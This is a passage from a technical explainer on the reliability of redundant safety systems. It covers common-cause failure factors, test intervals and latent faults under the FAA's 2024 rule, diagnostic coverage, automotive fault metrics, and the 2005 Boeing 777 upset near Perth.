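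The estimate for a particular component can rest on very little evidence. Between 2006 and 2020, emergency diesel generators in American plants had 153.4 independent failures to start (the analysts' counts include fractions) and one common-cause event. The analysts combine this record with the average for all components, which they give the same weight as 0.47 common-cause events among about 23 events in total. Adding the two gives 1.47 common-cause events among about 177, so α₂ for a pair is 0.83%, with a 90% uncertainty range of 0.09% to 2.2%. Without the one recorded common-cause event, the estimate would have been 0.27%, and a second would have raised it to 1.4%.

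Estimates for larger groups need a further assumption. The analysts count the diesel event as one double failure in a pair. Nobody knows whether it would have disabled a third generator, so for a group of three they enter it as half a double failure and half a triple failure. Earlier American estimates used a factor of 0.85 instead of 0.5. Later analysts found that factor very conservative. Part of the decline from two channels to four in the table above therefore comes from how the analysts chose to convert events between groups of different sizes.

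The travelling screens that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water are at the other end of the range. When extreme conditions outside, such as a surge of debris, clog one screen, they often clog its neighbour. The estimate is 15% for a pair and still 2.5% for a group of four.

### Values from a checklist

A manufacturer with a new product has no failure history to pool. IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), provides a method for such cases in Part 6. The assessor answers 37 questions about eight kinds of defence, covering the system's design, construction and operation. Each answer has a fixed score, and the total gives a value of β.

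The standard uses one value, β, for dangerous failures that automatic diagnostics miss and another, β_D, for those they detect. The rate of shared dangerous failures is β times the rate of undetected dangerous failures plus β_D times the rate of detected ones. The method covers only hardware, so a good score is no evidence against two copies of a program failing together.

The values of β used in practice tend to be higher than the American averages. The 61508 Association's worked example, *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), uses 10% for pressure transmitters and valves and 2% for the logic between them. The IAEA guide suggested 10% as a cautious default for components with little or no data, and 20% as a reasonable worst case. For the pair of 1-in-1,000 channels, raising β from 2% to 10% increases failures from 21 to 101 per million demands, which can determine whether a design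 meets its target.

### Criticisms of the values

Most of the dispute is about the data. The IAEA guide cites two comparison exercises from 1987, one European and one Scandinavian, in which the choice of model hardly mattered as long as analysts used consistent data. This is reassuring about the models, but the data are still open to challenge.

One problem is that common-cause events are becoming rare. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that American plants had 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 and 3.3 a year in 2017–2020. Only two events in the later period were complete failures of a whole group. The decline is good for the plants, but it leaves less data for the estimates, and statisticians may need a new method if the trend continues. For now, they use a rolling 15-year window, which keeps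 the data recent but discards older events.

When a component has few recorded failures, its estimate comes mainly from data on other equipment. The vacuum breakers that protect some reactor containments had 6.2 independent failures to open and no common-cause events, but their α₂ is 1.6%, twice the figure for the diesel generators, which did have an event. There is no evidence in the vacuum breakers' own record that they are more prone to common-cause failure, and they have had too few failures to move the estimate far from the average.

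In response, the laboratory has calculated separate starting averages for pumps, valves, strainers, generators and everything else. The averages for pumps and generators are about 40–70% below the general one, while those for strainers are two to three times as high. Ma and colleagues recommend using estimates based on these averages in place of the existing ones until the next update, which they planned for 2026 using data from 2011 to 2025. The separate averages are a more sensible starting point, but the estimate for a component with no recorded events still relies on data from other components.

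The nuclear industry also complains that ordinary alpha factors don't separate failures by cause. After a pump fails because its room was too damp, analysts want to know how likely the next pump was to fail as well, but an ordinary factor combines dampness with design errors, bad maintenance and every other cause. The laboratory has responded with separate factors for each group of causes. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, the general α₂ is 1.07%, but it is 3.47%, more than three times as high, when the cause is environmental. To get enough events for each cause, the analysts have to combine different components and kinds of failure, and Ma and colleagues consider the result more uncertain than the estimates by component.

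The checklist in IEC 61508 uses expert judgement to make up for the shortage of recorded events. Govardhan Rao argues that the resulting values are often too conservative, which can lead designers to add features that raise cost and complexity, and that the questions reflect the technology of the time they were written. Railway safety records also suggested that operation was the main source of common-cause failures, whereas the checklist gives most weight to design. If so, a railway could earn a good score without addressing the main source of these failures. The thesis keeps the checklist approach because its great advantage is that it works without failure data, but proposes new questions and a scoring system that assessors can extend. Someone will still have to decide how much each answer is worth.

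All the standard models also assume that the channels in a group are identical. The IAEA guide describes four valves with the same design, test method and test frequency. In an accident, the two inside the reactor containment have to open in much harsher conditions than the two outside, which operators can sometimes also open by hand. The guide recommends treating the inner pair as a separate group. It adds that no data exist for the simultaneous failure of very many components, such as the 14 or so relief valves on some reactors, so those estimates depend on engineering judgement.

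O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, account for partly similar channels by giving each coupling factor its own share of the total. In their illustration, pumps 1 and 2 share a maintenance team and a location, while pumps 1 and 3 share only an installation procedure. If a pair shared all three factors, α₂ would be 4%. For pumps 1 and 2 it is 3.9%, and for pumps 1 and 3 it is 0.1%. A designer can see from this that a third pump in another room, with another team, is worth much more than a third pump beside the first two. O'Connor and Mosleh concede that their model keeps the main weakness of the older ones, because it takes a ratio from past failures elsewhere and assumes that the ratio holds for the plant in question.

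## How long a fault stays hidden, and why it matters

The calculations so far have taken Q, the probability that a channel fails on demand, as given. For standby equipment, Q depends heavily on how often the equipment is tested. If a shutdown valve is tested yearly and its spring breaks the day after a test, the valve could be useless for the 364 days until the next test.

Rausand's *Reliability of Safety Systems* defines a proof test as one that reveals undetected faults so that staff can restore the system to its designed function. Automatic diagnostics find some faults much sooner, but the calculations below concern faults that stay hidden until somebody tests or checks the part.

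### The average over a test interval

Let λ be the rate of undetected failures per hour and τ the number of hours between tests. Assume that λ is constant, that every test finds every fault, and that repairs take no time. The probability that a channel has failed by t hours after its last test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt as long as λt is small. It rises in a nearly straight line from zero just after one test to λτ just before the next. An emergency could come at any point along the line, so the chance that the channel is dead when needed is the line's average height, which is half its peak:

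Average unavailability of one channel ≈ λτ/2

Suppose a channel has 2 undetected failures per million hours and staff test it once a year, or every 8,760 hours. Then λτ is 0.0175 and the average unavailability is about 0.0088. On average, the channel is down for 77 hours a year without staff knowing.

In a 1oo2 pair with independent failures, the chance that both channels are dead at time t is (λt)². The average of t² between 0 and τ is τ²/3, so for a pair tested on the same day:

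Average unavailability of the pair ≈ (λτ)²/3

With the same figures, the pair's average unavailability is about 0.0001. Squaring the single-channel average of 0.0088 would give 0.000077, which is a quarter too low. Although the channels fail independently, both were last tested on the same day, so their probabilities of having failed rise and peak together. Just before the yearly test, the pair's unavailability is 0.0003, three times its average.

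Shared causes add βλτ/2. With a beta factor of 5%, this adds 0.00044 and brings the pair's total to about 0.0005. The table gives the results for other intervals as failures per million demands.

| Time between tests | One channel | 1oo2, independent | 1oo2, β = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 730 | 0.7 | 37 |
| Six months | 4,380 | 26 | 242 |
| One year | 8,760 | 102 | 530 |
| Five years | 43,800 | 2,560 | 4,500 |

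Redundancy is worth less the longer faults can stay hidden between tests. If failures are independent, a second channel makes failure about 1,000 times less likely with monthly tests, 86 times with yearly tests and 17 times with a test every five years. More frequent testing helps less when the channels share causes of failure. Going from yearly to monthly tests cuts the independent pair's failures by a factor of 144, but with β at 5% the factor is only 14, because shared failures fall in proportion to the test interval rather than to its square.

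Staff can get part of this benefit without extra tests by testing the two channels six months apart. The channels are then no longer most likely to be dead at the same time, and the independent failures' contribution falls from (λτ)²/3 to 5(λτ)²/24. A shared failure is also found sooner, because one channel or the other is tested every six months. With yearly tests of each channel and β at 5%, the pair's failures drop from 530 to about 280 per million demands.

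### A hidden fault followed by an active failure

In many aircraft systems, a main part does the work while a backup stands by. If the main part fails, the crew know at once, but the backup can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose each part fails once per 100,000 hours on average, and mechanics check the backup every 1,000 hours.

By the formula above, the backup has failed 0.5% of the time, so there is a 0.5% chance that it is unavailable when the main part fails. The aircraft therefore loses both at a rate of 0.00001 × 0.005, or 5 in 100 million per hour. A check before every five-hour flight would reduce this to 2.5 in 10 billion per hour, 200 times less with the same parts. In a fleet that flies 3 million hours a year, an aircraft would lose both parts about once every 1,300 years instead of about once every 7 years.

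This calculation covers only the cases where the backup fails first. The main part could also fail first, and the backup could then fail before landing. On five-hour flights, that adds 2.5 in 10 billion per hour. The addition is negligible if mechanics check the backup every 1,000 hours, but if they check it before every flight, the two orders are equally likely, so including the second doubles the total.

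Sometimes two events cause harm only if they happen in a particular order. If an engine's fire extinguisher fails before a fire, the crew cannot put the fire out, but if it fails after putting the fire out, that fire does no further damage. In such cases, the FAA expects the analyst to use the probability of the harmful order; counting both orders would overstate the risk.

### Becoming broken and being broken

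A different calculation applies when two failures stay hidden even after both have happened. *Latent Catastrophe*, on the mathematics website MathPages, works through an example with two parts that fail about 0.17 and 0.33 times per million hours, 7.5-hour flights, and a check every 1,400 hours. The chance that both parts are broken during a flight, divided by the length of the flight, is about 5 in a billion per hour. If losing both parts triggers a warning and mechanics repair them before the next flight, the figure falls to 0.08 in a billion per hour.

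The probability of a double failure falls in the same way if losing both parts destroys the aircraft. A crash is noticed at once, so the double failure cannot last beyond the flight on which it happens. MathPages describes the repair in this case as "replacement of the airplane". A double failure that stays hidden is not yet a catastrophe. It matters only if a third failure follows, so its acceptable probability is correspondingly higher. This resolves the apparent paradox that a double failure seems to become less likely merely because it is deadly.

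Analysts can make mistakes because saying that a failure condition "occurs" during a flight can mean either that it begins during the flight or that it is present during it. MathPages' *Failure Rates and Normalized Probabilities* criticises an example in ARP 4761, an industry guide to aircraft safety assessment, for calculating how often a hidden double failure begins and presenting the result as the chance that it is present. With one part checked every 500 hours, another every 2,500 hours and five-hour flights, the double failure begins about 0.27 times per billion hours. The chance that it is present is 12.8 in a billion per flight hour, almost fifty times as high. The lower figure is right for a double failure that is noticed immediately, but it doesn't count the later flights on which an unnoticed one persists.

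### Why an average was not enough

The aircraft that loses both parts at an average rate of 5 in 100 million per hour is always flying at either a much lower risk or a much higher one. The risk is lower for the 99.5% of the time that its backup works. For the other 0.5%, the backup has failed, so a single further failure, at a rate of 1 in 100,000 per hour, would mean losing both. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments*, a proposal published in December 2022, calls the risk on a particular flight with a known or unknown fault its "specific risk", in contrast to the average risk over all flights of the type.

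The FAA gives the 1991 loss of a Lauda Air Boeing 767 as an example. In its account, the aircraft took off with undetected contamination in a control valve of a thrust reverser, the device that redirects an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. A short circuit then combined with the contamination to deploy the reverser in flight, and the aircraft crashed, killing 223 people.

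The agency also found reports of hidden failures that could have led to accidents but did not. Among them were a faulty switch for an engine's fire extinguisher and a failed brake in the system that moves the wing flaps and slats. With the brake failed, a broken driveshaft in the same system could have caused a loss of control. These reports show that airliners were flying with backups that no longer worked. They don't show how often hidden failures happen, because an undetected failure produces no report.

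### The 2024 rule

The FAA's final rule, *System Safety Assessments*, adopted in August 2024, added two requirements for latent failures to 14 CFR 25.1309, the main safety regulation for the systems of large aircraft. It applies to manufacturers seeking certification of new designs. The existing requirements remain, including the ban on catastrophic single failures and the guideline of one in a billion per flight hour.

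Paragraph (b)(4) covers every "significant latent failure", meaning a latent failure that could combine with one or more other failures or events to produce a hazardous or catastrophic condition. The manufacturer must eliminate each one as far as practical, and otherwise minimise the time it can stay hidden. A latent failure is exempt if the system would meet the targets for catastrophic and hazardous conditions even with that failure already present, because meeting them then doesn't depend on the affected part working.

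Paragraph (b)(5) covers catastrophes that need only two failures, either of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must also show that:

- adding more fault tolerance is impractical;
- once any one latent failure has happened, the average probability that later active failures complete the catastrophe is "remote", or no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour;
- for each active failure, the probabilities of all the latent failures that could combine with it add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

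The limit of 1 in 100,000 per hour caps the risk on a flight whose backup has already failed, and the limit of 1 in 1,000 keeps such flights rare.

In the accompanying guidance, the FAA wants manufacturers to reveal hidden failures through reliable monitoring wherever practical. Where monitoring is impractical, it prefers checks that pilots start or the equipment runs automatically, such as at power-up, over maintenance at long intervals. If a calculation depends on a maintenance check, the interval must be enforceable. Before 2024 the regulations did not require such inspections, although the industry commonly carried them out. The FAA now requires manufacturers to list the necessary ones among the aircraft's airworthiness limitations.

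### The dispute over 1 in 1,000

The 2022 proposal would have gone further by applying the limit of 1 in 1,000 to every significant latent failure that a manufacturer could not practically eliminate, however many other failures it would take to cause harm. A manufacturer could have exceeded the limit only if it persuaded the FAA that meeting it was impractical.

Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that a hidden fault would have to meet the limit even if it mattered only in combination with three or four others. Suppose a hidden fault leads to a catastrophe only if three other parts also fail on the same flight, each with a chance of 1 in 10,000. The chance of all three failing is 1 in a trillion, so the catastrophe is extremely improbable even if the hidden fault is always present. Frequent checks for that fault would cost money and achieve almost nothing.

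The Brazilian and Canadian regulators and the manufacturer Bombardier also asked the FAA to drop the general limit, because the European rule had none. The FAA agreed, noting that the working group behind the proposal had recommended the limit in 2010 only for catastrophes involving two failures. The final rule therefore requires the 1 in 1,000 limit only in those cases. For other latent failures, the FAA moved the limit to the guidance, where meeting it is one acceptable way for a manufacturer to show that it has minimised the time a failure can stay hidden.

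Garmin's argument is sound as long as the other failures are independent. If one cause could disable all three parts, the chance of losing them is far higher than 1 in a trillion, and the hidden fault matters a great deal. The FAA's broad definition of a single failure appears to cover this case. It would count the loss of all three parts as one failure and the hidden fault as a second, so the mandatory limit would apply again. How well the narrower limit works therefore depends on how carefully manufacturers look for shared causes.

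### How the European text differs

The European rule, in force since January 2020, also limits the combined probability of the latent failures in a two-failure catastrophe to 1 in 1,000. Sofema Aviation Services (2024), a training company, reproduces the rule's text, which requires manufacturers to show that additional "redundancy" is impractical. The American rule uses "fault tolerance" instead, because the FAA thought manufacturers might read "redundancy" as an instruction to use a particular kind of design. The European rule also uses "evident failure" where the American rule uses "active failure".

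The one substantive difference is that the European text has no exemption for systems that would meet their targets with the latent failure already present, so a manufacturer must still eliminate the failure or minimise its duration. The FAA added the exemption at Garmin's request and expects it to make little difference, because a manufacturer who uses it has to make the pessimistic assumption that the part has already failed.

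### Applying the limits to the example

The strictness of the 1 in 1,000 limit depends on how the analyst counts exposure. The average chance that a hidden part has failed is λτ/2, but the FAA's guidance multiplies the failure rate by the whole exposure time, which gives λτ, the chance at the end of the interval, when it is highest. The backup in the earlier example fails once per 100,000 hours and is checked every 1,000 hours, so by the FAA's method its chance of having failed is 1 in 100, ten times the limit.

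Some hidden failures show up only in a workshop test after mechanics have removed the unit for another reason, rather than in a scheduled check. In such cases, the FAA accepts the typical time between removals as the exposure time if the manufacturer can show that removals happen often enough.

The table applies the limits to the example, assuming that losing both parts would be catastrophic. It uses the whole exposure time throughout, so the rates of losing both are twice the averages given earlier.

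| Check on the backup | Chance that it has failed by the next check | Loss of both per billion hours | Within 1 in 1,000? | Within 1 in a billion per hour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 1,000 hours | 1 in 100 | 100 | No | No |
| Every 100 hours | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | Yes | No |
| Every 10 hours | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Every flight (5 hours) | 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 | Does not apply | Yes |

A check every 100 hours would satisfy the new limit, but the older target of one in a billion is stricter here and requires a check about every 10 hours. The FAA gives the same result in its guidance, where the chance of a latent failure must not exceed 1 in 10,000 if the remaining part fails once per 100,000 hours. A fuller method in the same guidance averages the probability over all flights between checks, which would allow about 20 hours between them. If mechanics check the backup before every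 flight, its failure cannot stay hidden for more than one flight, so paragraph (b)(5) no longer applies.

The new limit has more effect when the main part is very reliable, because under the old target alone that reliability could make up for a backup that was often not working. In one of the FAA's worked examples, the active failure happens once per 10 million hours and the latent one 4 times per million hours, with a check every 1,000 hours. The combined failure rate is 0.4 in a billion per hour, well within the older target. But the chance of the latent failure reaches 4 in 1,000 by the end of the interval, which exceeds the new limit, so the manufacturer would have to shorten the interval to 250 hours.

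Another FAA example shows why the analyst has to add up the rates of the active failures. Once a latent failure has happened, either of two active failures will cause a catastrophe. One happens once per 100,000 hours and the other twice. The rarer one alone would just meet the limit for "remote", but the relevant rate is their sum, 3 per 100,000 hours, so the design does not meet the limit.

### When testing leaves a fault behind

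All these formulas assume that a test leaves the part in working order. If staff sometimes forget to reconnect something after a test, and nobody notices until the next one, the channel's average unavailability becomes about λτ/2 + p, where p is the chance that a test leaves a fault behind. More frequent testing reduces λτ/2 but not p. If p is 1 in 1,000, the channel with 2 undetected failures per million hours has an unavailability of about 0.0017 with monthly tests, and more than half of that comes from faults left by testing.

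Tests can also take equipment out of service. If each test does so for d hours, it adds d/τ to the unavailability, and this part grows as tests become more frequent. The sum of λτ/2 and d/τ is smallest when τ = √(2d/λ). For the same channel and a four-hour test, that interval is 2,000 hours, or about twelve weeks, and testing monthly instead would make the channel less available.

The FAA accepts a longer interval between checks under paragraph (b)(4) where meeting the limit of 1 in 1,000 would require complicated or invasive work between flights, so that a properly equipped maintenance facility can do the work instead. It does not consider it feasible to quantify the probability of maintenance errors, so weighing more frequent checks against the mistakes they may cause is a matter of judgement.

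The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 may have involved such a mistake. When the reactor's main feedwater pumps stopped, three emergency pumps started as intended, but no water reached the steam generators because the valves in both supply lines were closed. Lights on the control panel showed the valves' positions, but a maintenance tag covered one light and nobody noticed the other. The operators discovered the closed valves after about eight minutes and opened them.

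Staff had closed both valves two days earlier for a routine test of the emergency pumps. The presidential commission that investigated the accident could not establish whether the valves had stayed closed since the test or had been reopened and later closed by mistake, possibly in the first moments of the accident. The commission concluded that the eight-minute loss of emergency feedwater did not significantly affect the outcome, though it added to the operators' confusion.

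If the test was responsible, one procedure had disabled both lines, and the three pumps gave no protection. A single mistake that disables a whole redundant group, with probability p, adds p to the group's probability of failure, whereas two independent mistakes would add p². For the independent pair of channels with yearly tests, a 1 in 10,000 chance that a test leaves both disabled would double the average unavailability.

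## Detected and undetected faults: separate rates and separate duties

Many devices also test themselves between proof tests. A pressure transmitter can raise an alarm if its signal goes out of range, and a safety computer can check its own memory continually. A fault these diagnostics find lasts only until somebody repairs it, while one they miss lasts until the next proof test or emergency. IEC 61508 therefore divides dangerous failures, which disable a safety function, into detected and undetected and gives each group its own rate. Diagnostic coverage is the detected rate divided by the total dangerous rate.

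Sources differ on what "detected" means. IEC 61508 classes a failure as detected if automatic diagnostics reveal it. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Failures and Failure Classification*, prefer the definition in ISO TR 12489, which requires the failure to be immediately evident to operating and maintenance staff.

### Where the downtime comes from

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, derive the standard's formulas by giving each kind of failure its own average downtime. An undetected failure lasts half a test interval on average, plus the repair. A detected one lasts only for the time it takes to restore the channel. Leaving out the short repair after a proof test, this gives:

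Average unavailability ≈ (undetected rate × τ/2) + (detected rate × repair time)

Suppose a channel has 20 dangerous failures per million hours, its diagnostics detect 90% of them, staff test it once a year and a repair takes 8 hours. The 2 undetected failures per million hours contribute 0.00876 to the channel's unavailability, as in the earlier example with yearly tests. The 18 detected failures contribute 0.000018 × 8, or 0.000144. The undetected failures cause about 98% of the downtime, which is 77 hours a year, while the detected failures cause a little over one hour.

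The table shows how far different improvements would help.

| Change to the channel | Failures per million demands |
|---|---|
| None | 8,904 |
| Repairs take 4 hours instead of 8 | 8,832 |
| Proof tests every six months | 4,524 |
| Diagnostic coverage of 95% | 4,532 |
| Diagnostic coverage of 99% | 1,034 |

Faster repairs would barely reduce this channel's downtime here, but they would matter on the seabed, where a repair can take weeks. If each repair took about 20 days, detected failures would account for half of the channel's downtime.

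Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2009), in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, object that adding the two parts together also treats an hour of known downtime as equal to an hour of unknown downtime. When staff know that a shutdown valve has failed, they can arrange other protection or stop production until it works again. The method in their handbook, which the Norwegian oil industry uses, therefore reports known downtime separately. According to VDE Verlag, a German guideline from 2007 counts only dangerous undetected faults. Doing so would change the result for the example channel by less than 2%, but it could leave out much of the risk for seabed equipment that keeps running while it waits for repair.

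### How much diagnostics find

Coverage of 90% is high for equipment in the field. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021) bases its coverage estimates mainly on operating experience on Norwegian oil and gas facilities, manufacturers' certificates and expert judgement.

| Device | Dangerous failures per million hours | Diagnostic coverage | Undetected failures per million hours |
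|---|---|---|---|
| Position switch | 1.2 | 5% | 1.1 |
| Pressure transmitter | 1.36 | 65% | 0.48 |
| Level transmitter | 6.3 | 70% | 1.9 |

The position switch has dangerous failures less often than the pressure transmitter, but its hidden failures are more than twice as frequent. If staff test both devices equally often, a buyer who compared only the total failure rates would choose the one more likely to be out of service in an emergency.

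Within one safety function, diagnostic coverage can matter more than the total failure rate. In the 61508 Association's worked example, a pressure transmitter and a central processor each have about 1.3 dangerous failures per million hours. Diagnostics detect about 62% of the transmitter's failures and 99.6% of the processor's, so the transmitter has about a hundred times as many undetected failures. The valves, with coverage of only 16%, account for about 81% of the function's probability of failure on demand, while the logic accounts for less than 0.2%.

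These results are sensitive to errors in the coverage figure. If the example channel's true coverage is 80% instead of 90%, it has twice as many hidden failures and almost twice the downtime. Hauge and colleagues list over-optimistic coverage among the reasons manufacturers' predictions are sometimes ten or more times better than operating experience.

Engineers can also inflate coverage by counting an infrequent test as a diagnostic. For example, operators can move some valves partway during production to show that they are not stuck, but Ottermo and colleagues would normally count this as an incomplete proof test. They cite a suggestion that an automatic test should count as a diagnostic only if it runs at least 100 times as often as demands occur.

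### What an undetected fault calls for

Nobody can respond to undetected faults, so the designer and the maintenance planner have to deal with them in advance. They can improve the diagnostics, shorten the test interval or add a channel so that the function survives one undetected fault.

Improving a proof test can help as much as running it more often, because some faults escape both the diagnostics and the test. Hauge and colleagues describe a gas detector that staff test by injecting gas through a special port. The detector passes even if its main ports are blocked and gas in the room cannot reach the sensor. Similarly, a test that applies pressure directly to a transmitter's diaphragm does not check the pipe between the transmitter and the process.

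The 61508 Association shows how to estimate the fraction of hidden faults that a test finds. Its example compares a valve's test procedure with records of how such valves fail. The procedure times the valve's movement and includes a visual inspection but no leak test. Internal leakage accounts for 15% of the recorded failures, so the test's coverage is 85%.

If staff test the example channel this way every year and restore it to as-new condition every ten years, hidden faults make it unavailable 2.1% of the time. The figure would be 0.9% if the yearly test found every fault. Faults that the yearly test misses cause almost two-thirds of the 2.1%, and more frequent tests of the same kind would not find them. In the Association's example, realistic test coverage reduces the protection factor from 717 to 295.

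### What a detected fault calls for

The value of detecting a fault depends on the response to it. The usual first step, according to NTNU's teaching material, is an alarm at the equipment and in the control room. Hauge and colleagues stress the difference between a fault that shuts the process down automatically and one that only raises an alarm for an operator to act on. If the operator silences the alarm and leaves the channel unrepaired for a month, the 8-hour repair time assumed in the calculation is wrong.

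IEC 61508 provides formulas for the rate of dangerous failures per hour in equipment that works continuously or faces frequent demands. According to *Verification of the IEC 61508 PFH formula for 2oo3 configuration* (2020), these formulas assume that the equipment is put into a safe state when a dangerous failure is detected. An operator who keeps the equipment running after such a detection can't rely on the calculated rate.

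A safe state is easy to define for a gas plant, where closing the valves stops the flow. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent, so it has to isolate the faulty part and keep flying with the rest. Risknowlogy's *Graceful Degradation in Functional Safety* lists conditions for this kind of continued use, including reliable diagnostics and control of the time spent in the degraded state. Pilz, a maker of safety controls, likewise treats running factory machinery after a detected fault as an additional, time-limited function.

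### Reconfiguring a 2oo3 group

When diagnostics find one dead channel in a 2oo3 group, the system can stop the process or continue with the other two. If it continues, the design must specify how to count the dead channel's vote. If it counts as a vote for shutdown, either remaining channel can shut the plant down, so the group becomes 1oo2. If it counts as a vote against shutdown, both must agree, so the group becomes 2oo2. Without reconfiguration, the result depends on how the channel fails. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification* describes a voting circuit that becomes 1oo2 if one controller's output sticks open and 2oo2 if it sticks closed.

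The consequences are very different. The *Q2 2024 Issue* (2024) of PTQ, a magazine for refinery engineers, calculates them for channels with 0.02 dangerous undetected failures and 0.01 false trips a year, tested annually.

| Arrangement | Failures per million demands | False shutdowns |
|---|---|---|
| 2oo3, before the failure | 400 | About once in 3,000 years |
| 1oo2 | 130 | About once in 50 years |
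| 2oo2 | 20,000 | About once in 10,000 years |
| Immediate shutdown | None while stopped | One, now |

On these figures, switching to 1oo2 makes the group somewhat safer than it was with three working channels but causes many more false shutdowns. Switching to 2oo2 makes it fail on demand 50 times as often.

These are long-run averages, and a group may spend only a few hours in either state. Suppose three of the earlier example channels form a 2oo3 group and fail independently. One will have a detected failure about every two years. If the group runs as 2oo2 for the 8 hours of each repair, its overall probability of failing on demand rises by about 2%. If it runs as 2oo2 for 30 days each time, the probability roughly triples. A firm limit on that time may therefore matter more than the choice of vote.

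The calculation is not valid if the detected failure is the first sign of a shared cause. A grid disturbance or a bad batch of parts may already be affecting the other two channels, so staff should check them before relying on either arrangement. Risknowlogy advises against continuing in a degraded state where vulnerability to common causes is high.

Immediate shutdown can surprise people who expect a 2oo3 group to tolerate any single failure. Reliabilityweb's *Why a Single Safety Controller Failure Triggered a Gas Turbine Trip*, an engineer's account of an incident at an unnamed plant, describes a turbine with three safety controllers. Over about ten minutes, one controller overran its time limits, lost synchronisation with the others and stopped communicating properly. The system classed this as a dangerous detected fault and disabled the controller's outputs. The logs then showed simultaneous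 fire, gas and emergency-button signals, although there was no emergency, and the turbine stopped.

The account calls this "an intended protective action, not a spurious malfunction". That explains why the faulty controller went to its safe state, but not why the two healthy controllers failed to outvote it. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* lists dangerous detected failures among the causes of spurious shutdowns. "Spurious shutdown" seems the better description, because the plant lost its turbine without a fire or a gas leak, even if every component followed its specification. Ten minutes of diagnostic alarms had also given staff a brief chance to intervene.

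### The metrics for cars

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, has separate metrics for faults that are dangerous alone and faults that are dangerous only in combination with another. A single-point fault can violate a safety goal by itself because no safety mechanism covers it. A residual fault is one that an existing safety mechanism fails to catch. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* gives the standard's definition of a latent fault as one that matters only in combination with another fault and that neither a safety mechanism nor the driver detects within a set time. This is narrower than the FAA's definition, which doesn't require a second fault.

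The metrics are calculated from failure rates:

Single-point fault metric = 1 − (single-point rate + residual rate) / total rate

Latent-fault metric = 1 − latent rate / (total rate − single-point rate − residual rate)

The total covers all faults in the safety-related hardware, including harmless ones. The targets depend on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D (the strictest). *SG- Safety Goal*, an engineering blog post, lists the single-point targets, and Systems Synapse, another blog, discusses the latent-fault targets. Level A has no target for either metric.

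| Level | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric |
|---|---|---|
| ASIL B | at least 90% | at least 60% |
| ASIL C | at least 97% | at least 80% |
| ASIL D | at least 99% | at least 90% |

A steering controller might have a main processor and a separate monitor that switches the motor off if the processor malfunctions. Suppose the processor has 600 faults per billion hours, all dangerous on their own if the monitor misses them. The monitor catches 99%, leaving 6 residual faults. The monitor itself has 400 faults per billion hours, which matter only if the processor also fails. A self-test each time the car starts finds 90% of those, leaving 40 latent faults. The single-point metric is 1 − 6/1,000, or 99.4%, and the latent-fault metric is 1 − 40/994, or 96%. Both meet the level D targets.

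If the manufacturer removes the start-up test, the single-point metric stays at 99.4%, because a working monitor detects as many processor faults as before. The latent-fault metric drops to 59.8%, just below the target for level B. Without the test, cars would still drive normally, but more and more of those on the road would have a failed monitor.

Both metrics are ratios, so a design with ten times as many faults of every kind would get the same scores. Adding hardware whose faults are mostly harmless would even improve the scores. The standard therefore also has a metric for the rate of random hardware failures. Texas Instruments includes this metric alongside the two ratios in its analysis tool for chips.

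IEC 61508 has a similar ratio, the safe failure fraction, but its numerator includes failures that trip the system needlessly as well as dangerous failures that diagnostics detect. The Norwegian position switch has a safe failure fraction of 41%, although diagnostics detect only 5% of its dangerous failures.

### Detection as a chain

A system has to detect that something is wrong and identify the faulty part. It then has to report the fault to someone who can act on it and isolate the part so that its output does no harm. The part has to stay isolated, even after a restart, until someone repairs or replaces it.

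Diagnostic coverage measures only the first step in this chain. If diagnostics find 90% of the example channel's dangerous failures but the later steps work for only 95% of those, the system handles 85.5%. The remaining failures occur at 2.9 per million hours, compared with 2 if the later steps always worked, and may do as much harm as if nothing had detected them. Some may do more, because people and software that treat a part as isolated will not be monitoring it.

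### The Boeing 777 upset of 1 August 2005

An in-flight upset on a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 showed how much can depend on the later links in a chain of events. *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, describes the sequence.

The aircraft was climbing out of Perth on autopilot, bound for Kuala Lumpur. At about 36,500 feet, the instruments showed that it was close to flying both too fast and too slowly. The nose rose to about 18 degrees, the aircraft climbed to roughly 41,000 feet and its airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots, setting off the stall warning. The captain disconnected the autopilot and lowered the nose, but the autothrottle responded to the false low-speed indication by adding power. When the crew briefly re-engaged the autopilot, the nose rose again and the aircraft climbed another 2,000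 feet. They flew back to Perth by hand and landed with no injuries or damage.

The false data came from the air data inertial reference unit, which sent motion measurements to the flight controls, the autopilot and other systems. The unit had six accelerometers, six gyroscopes and four processors so that it could keep working after parts failed. Accelerometer 5 had failed on 13 June 2001. Most failed accelerometers produce no signal, but this one gave a high false reading. The unit stopped using it and recorded a maintenance message.

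The unit restarted whenever the aircraft's electrical system did. Its software did not check the stored fault record during start-up, so it no longer treated accelerometer 5 as failed. This had no effect on the flight controls while accelerometer 6 worked. About a second before the upset, accelerometer 6 failed. The software correctly excluded it, but began using accelerometer 5 again.

| Link | What happened after accelerometer 5 failed | Did it hold? |
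|---|---|---|
| Sense | The unit detected the failure | Yes |
| Identify | It stored a code for the faulty accelerometer | Yes |
| Announce | It recorded a message for maintenance staff, but none for the crew | Partly |
| Isolate | It stopped using the accelerometer | At first |
| Remember | After a restart, the software no longer treated the accelerometer as failed | No |
| Repair | Nobody had replaced the unit by August 2005 | No, but the rules allowed this |

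Four of the unit's six accelerometers still worked, and it continued to calculate position and ground speed correctly. Only the accelerations it sent to the flight controls and other systems were wrong, and it marked them as valid. More accelerometers would not have helped as long as the software could use a broken one.

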